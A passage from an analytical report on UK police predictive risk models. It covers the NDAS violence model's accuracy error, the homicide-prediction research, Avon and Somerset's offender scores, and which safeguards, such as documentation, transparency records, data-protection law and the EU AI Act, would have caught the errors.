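| Not rated "elevated risk" | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |

With so few people, the gap between 45% and 31% could easily be due to chance. Concentrating on the 29 would also have meant neglecting 11 of the 24 people who went on to commit serious violence. NDAS called the results preliminary and said the model was not ready for use.

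In July 2020 the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) unanimously advised rejecting the project. Members repeated earlier concerns that the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) had not shown how the model would improve decisions or why its accuracy was good enough, and had not set out safeguards against unjust or coercive treatment of young people. By November 2021 the model was on hold (NDAS, 2021).

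The committee was right to reject the model, but it did not uncover the false accuracy claim. It relied on figures from the developers, who withdrew them only because they happened to rebuild part of the data.

### The homicide-prediction research

In April 2025 the Guardian reported that the UK was creating a tool to identify the people most likely to kill. The Ministry of Justice replied that this was research only, not an operational tool. The work began in 2021, when the then prime minister asked whether sharing more police data could help the Probation Service assess the risk of serious violence. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*.

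The study covered 274,811 people who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before January 2015, and followed them for nine years. The label was a conviction for an offence that caused death or serious harm, apart from sexual and driving offences. In that time, courts convicted 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women of such an offence.

| Source | What it added |
|---|---|
| Delius, the probation case system | Supervision and court reports |
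| OASys, the risk assessment system | Answers to over 200 questions on needs and behaviour |
| Nomis, the prison database | Sentences and incidents in custody |
| Police National Computer | Convictions and cautions |
| Greater Manchester and West Midlands Police (two sources) | Dropped charges, incidents without a charge and police flags |

The researchers linked these sources by probabilistic matching, the method in the surname example, and checked inconsistent records by hand. They found conflicts between the criminal histories in Delius and those on the Police National Computer.

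On data it had not seen, the preferred model had a precision of 18% for men, meaning that 18% of the men it flagged were later convicted of serious violence. That is about four times the overall rate for men. Precision for women was 4.5%, or about one in 22, although the study's text gives roughly one in 15. The figure for women is uncertain because the test data included only about 70 women with a later conviction for serious violence. The model's accuracy for men was 93.5%, but flagging nobody would have scored 95.5%, so the researchers sensibly chose their models by a measure that combines precision and recall.

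Adding the two forces' data did not improve the model. The researchers think most of it duplicated information they already had, but the police data covered only about 8% of the people in the study. Data on incidents in prison was more useful. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to be convicted of serious violence later.

In their fairness test, Setchi and colleagues found similar false positive rates across five ethnic groups after adjusting for differences in conviction rates and characteristics such as age. The adjustment is sound if convictions reflect offending equally well in every group. But if police detect a larger share of offences in one group, the adjustment can hide the resulting bias, as Groups A and B illustrate.

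The ministry's reply about the project's status is accurate, but the research may still affect people. The Probation Service already uses risk scores, and the study recommends that future versions include violence and disorder in custody. It also encourages police forces to consider developing their own scores, preferably for people with convictions. When the study appeared, West Midlands Police was already testing two scores, but neither was in operational use. One measured the harm associated with a person's current offending, and the other predicted who would move on to more serious crime.

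### Avon and Somerset's offender scores

Avon and Somerset Police uses risk scores for individuals. Its Offender Management App was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people, according to Wilding and Burgess in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, an investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED. The force's audit data from July 2025 indicate that the app's model identifies a third of the people who go on to offend, and that a quarter of those it flags do not go on to offend.

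Out of 900 people who offend, the model would flag 300 and miss 600. It would also flag about 100 people who do not offend. These figures depend on what the police know, so some of those 100 may have offended without the police finding out.

John Pegram, who runs a local police accountability group, hired solicitors and spent months getting the force to confirm that he was on the app. It later told him that he had no risk score because the police had not linked him to any offence in the previous two years. By the force's explanation, a score requires only a link to an offence, not a conviction.

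The force also built models for other purposes. Eticas, an auditing company that reviewed performance data on 13 of them for WIRED, found that most had low precision and that some measures shifted sharply. One burglary model's precision stayed below 10% for more than three years. The force replied that it never deployed that model and that an automatic audit had kept running on an old file. It also said it updates or switches off models when it finds problems and was looking for an independent party to review them.

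The force gave WIRED a screenshot of a "bias check app" that compared average scores for white people and people of colour and reported no significant difference. Eticas objected that this does not test for discriminatory outcomes. Average scores can match even when the model makes more mistakes about one group, and the screenshot did not show how often the police detect offences in each group.

Two models that scored children's risk of exploitation originally combined police records with Bristol City Council's data on matters such as school absence. The police wanted to cover four more council areas but could not agree data sharing with those councils, so they rebuilt the models on police data alone. After this change, council staff found recent victims of sexual offences scoring lower than people who had committed burglaries. The council had stopped using the models by June 2023. When the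 non-profit Social Finance tried to test them that year, nobody could find the source code or the list of variables.

### Which safeguards would have caught the errors?

The most useful check on the violence model would have been to look up the 100 people it flagged in the West Midlands and count how many had been charged with a first gun or knife offence. The test covered 2015 and 2016, so the outcomes were already known in 2019. If the true number was below 20, an officer could have shown within a few days that the claim of 54 was wrong. At the November meeting, Dale said the team had not yet completed a full review of the people on the list.

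Such a check would not reveal unequal detection, because custody records share the label's bias. Revealing it requires evidence of offending that does not come from the police. Hospital records show who was stabbed but rarely who did it, so researchers would probably need confidential surveys that ask people about their own offending. These could show that Groups A and B offend equally often, even if researchers could not match individual answers to police records. However, respondents may lie about serious violence, and few will have committed any.

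Dataset documentation is a written account of who is in the data, what period it covers and how the developers defined each field. It should also list changes in the recording rules. If NDAS had defined a "first offence" in plain words and asked a second programmer to build the dataset from that description, the two versions would probably have differed. In Bristol, staff would have learned from documentation that the council data had gone, and Social Finance would have been able to test the models. Documentation cannot restore missing crimes, but the ethics committee could have learned from it that West Midlands Police was failing to record more than a fifth of reported violence.

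Published algorithm records are aimed at the public. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a template in which public bodies describe a tool's purpose, data and performance. It is mandatory for central government departments but not for police forces. PoliceAI's planned registry should include some of the same information. A record for the violence model would have repeated the 54% figure, because the developers believed it. Pegram first heard of Avon and Somerset's app in 2023, and a record would have let him learn about it well before then.

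The accuracy duty in UK data-protection law covers errors about individuals. Under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, police must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. They must also, as far as possible, separate facts from personal assessments, and suspects from convicted people, victims and witnesses. Under this duty, police should correct a false identity link or a disproved allegation left in an intelligence log if somebody notices it, but people can hardly challenge an entry they do not know exists. The duty does little about unequal detection, since every charge against Group A may be recorded correctly. A risk score of 30% is also not necessarily inaccurate because the person never offends.

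The European Union's AI Act bans some predictions however accurate they are. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess somebody's involvement in a crime using objective, verifiable facts. It also does not apply to British police operating in the UK.

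If the ban had applied in the West Midlands in 2019, NDAS would have had to show that its predictions were not based solely on profiling. It could have pointed to the officers who were to review each case, but the model still predicted a first serious offence from a person's past records and associates. A court might have stopped the project on those grounds without anyone discovering the coding error. A ruling on a score that predicts reoffending from proven convictions would be harder to foresee, because it would depend heavily on how courts interpret "solely".
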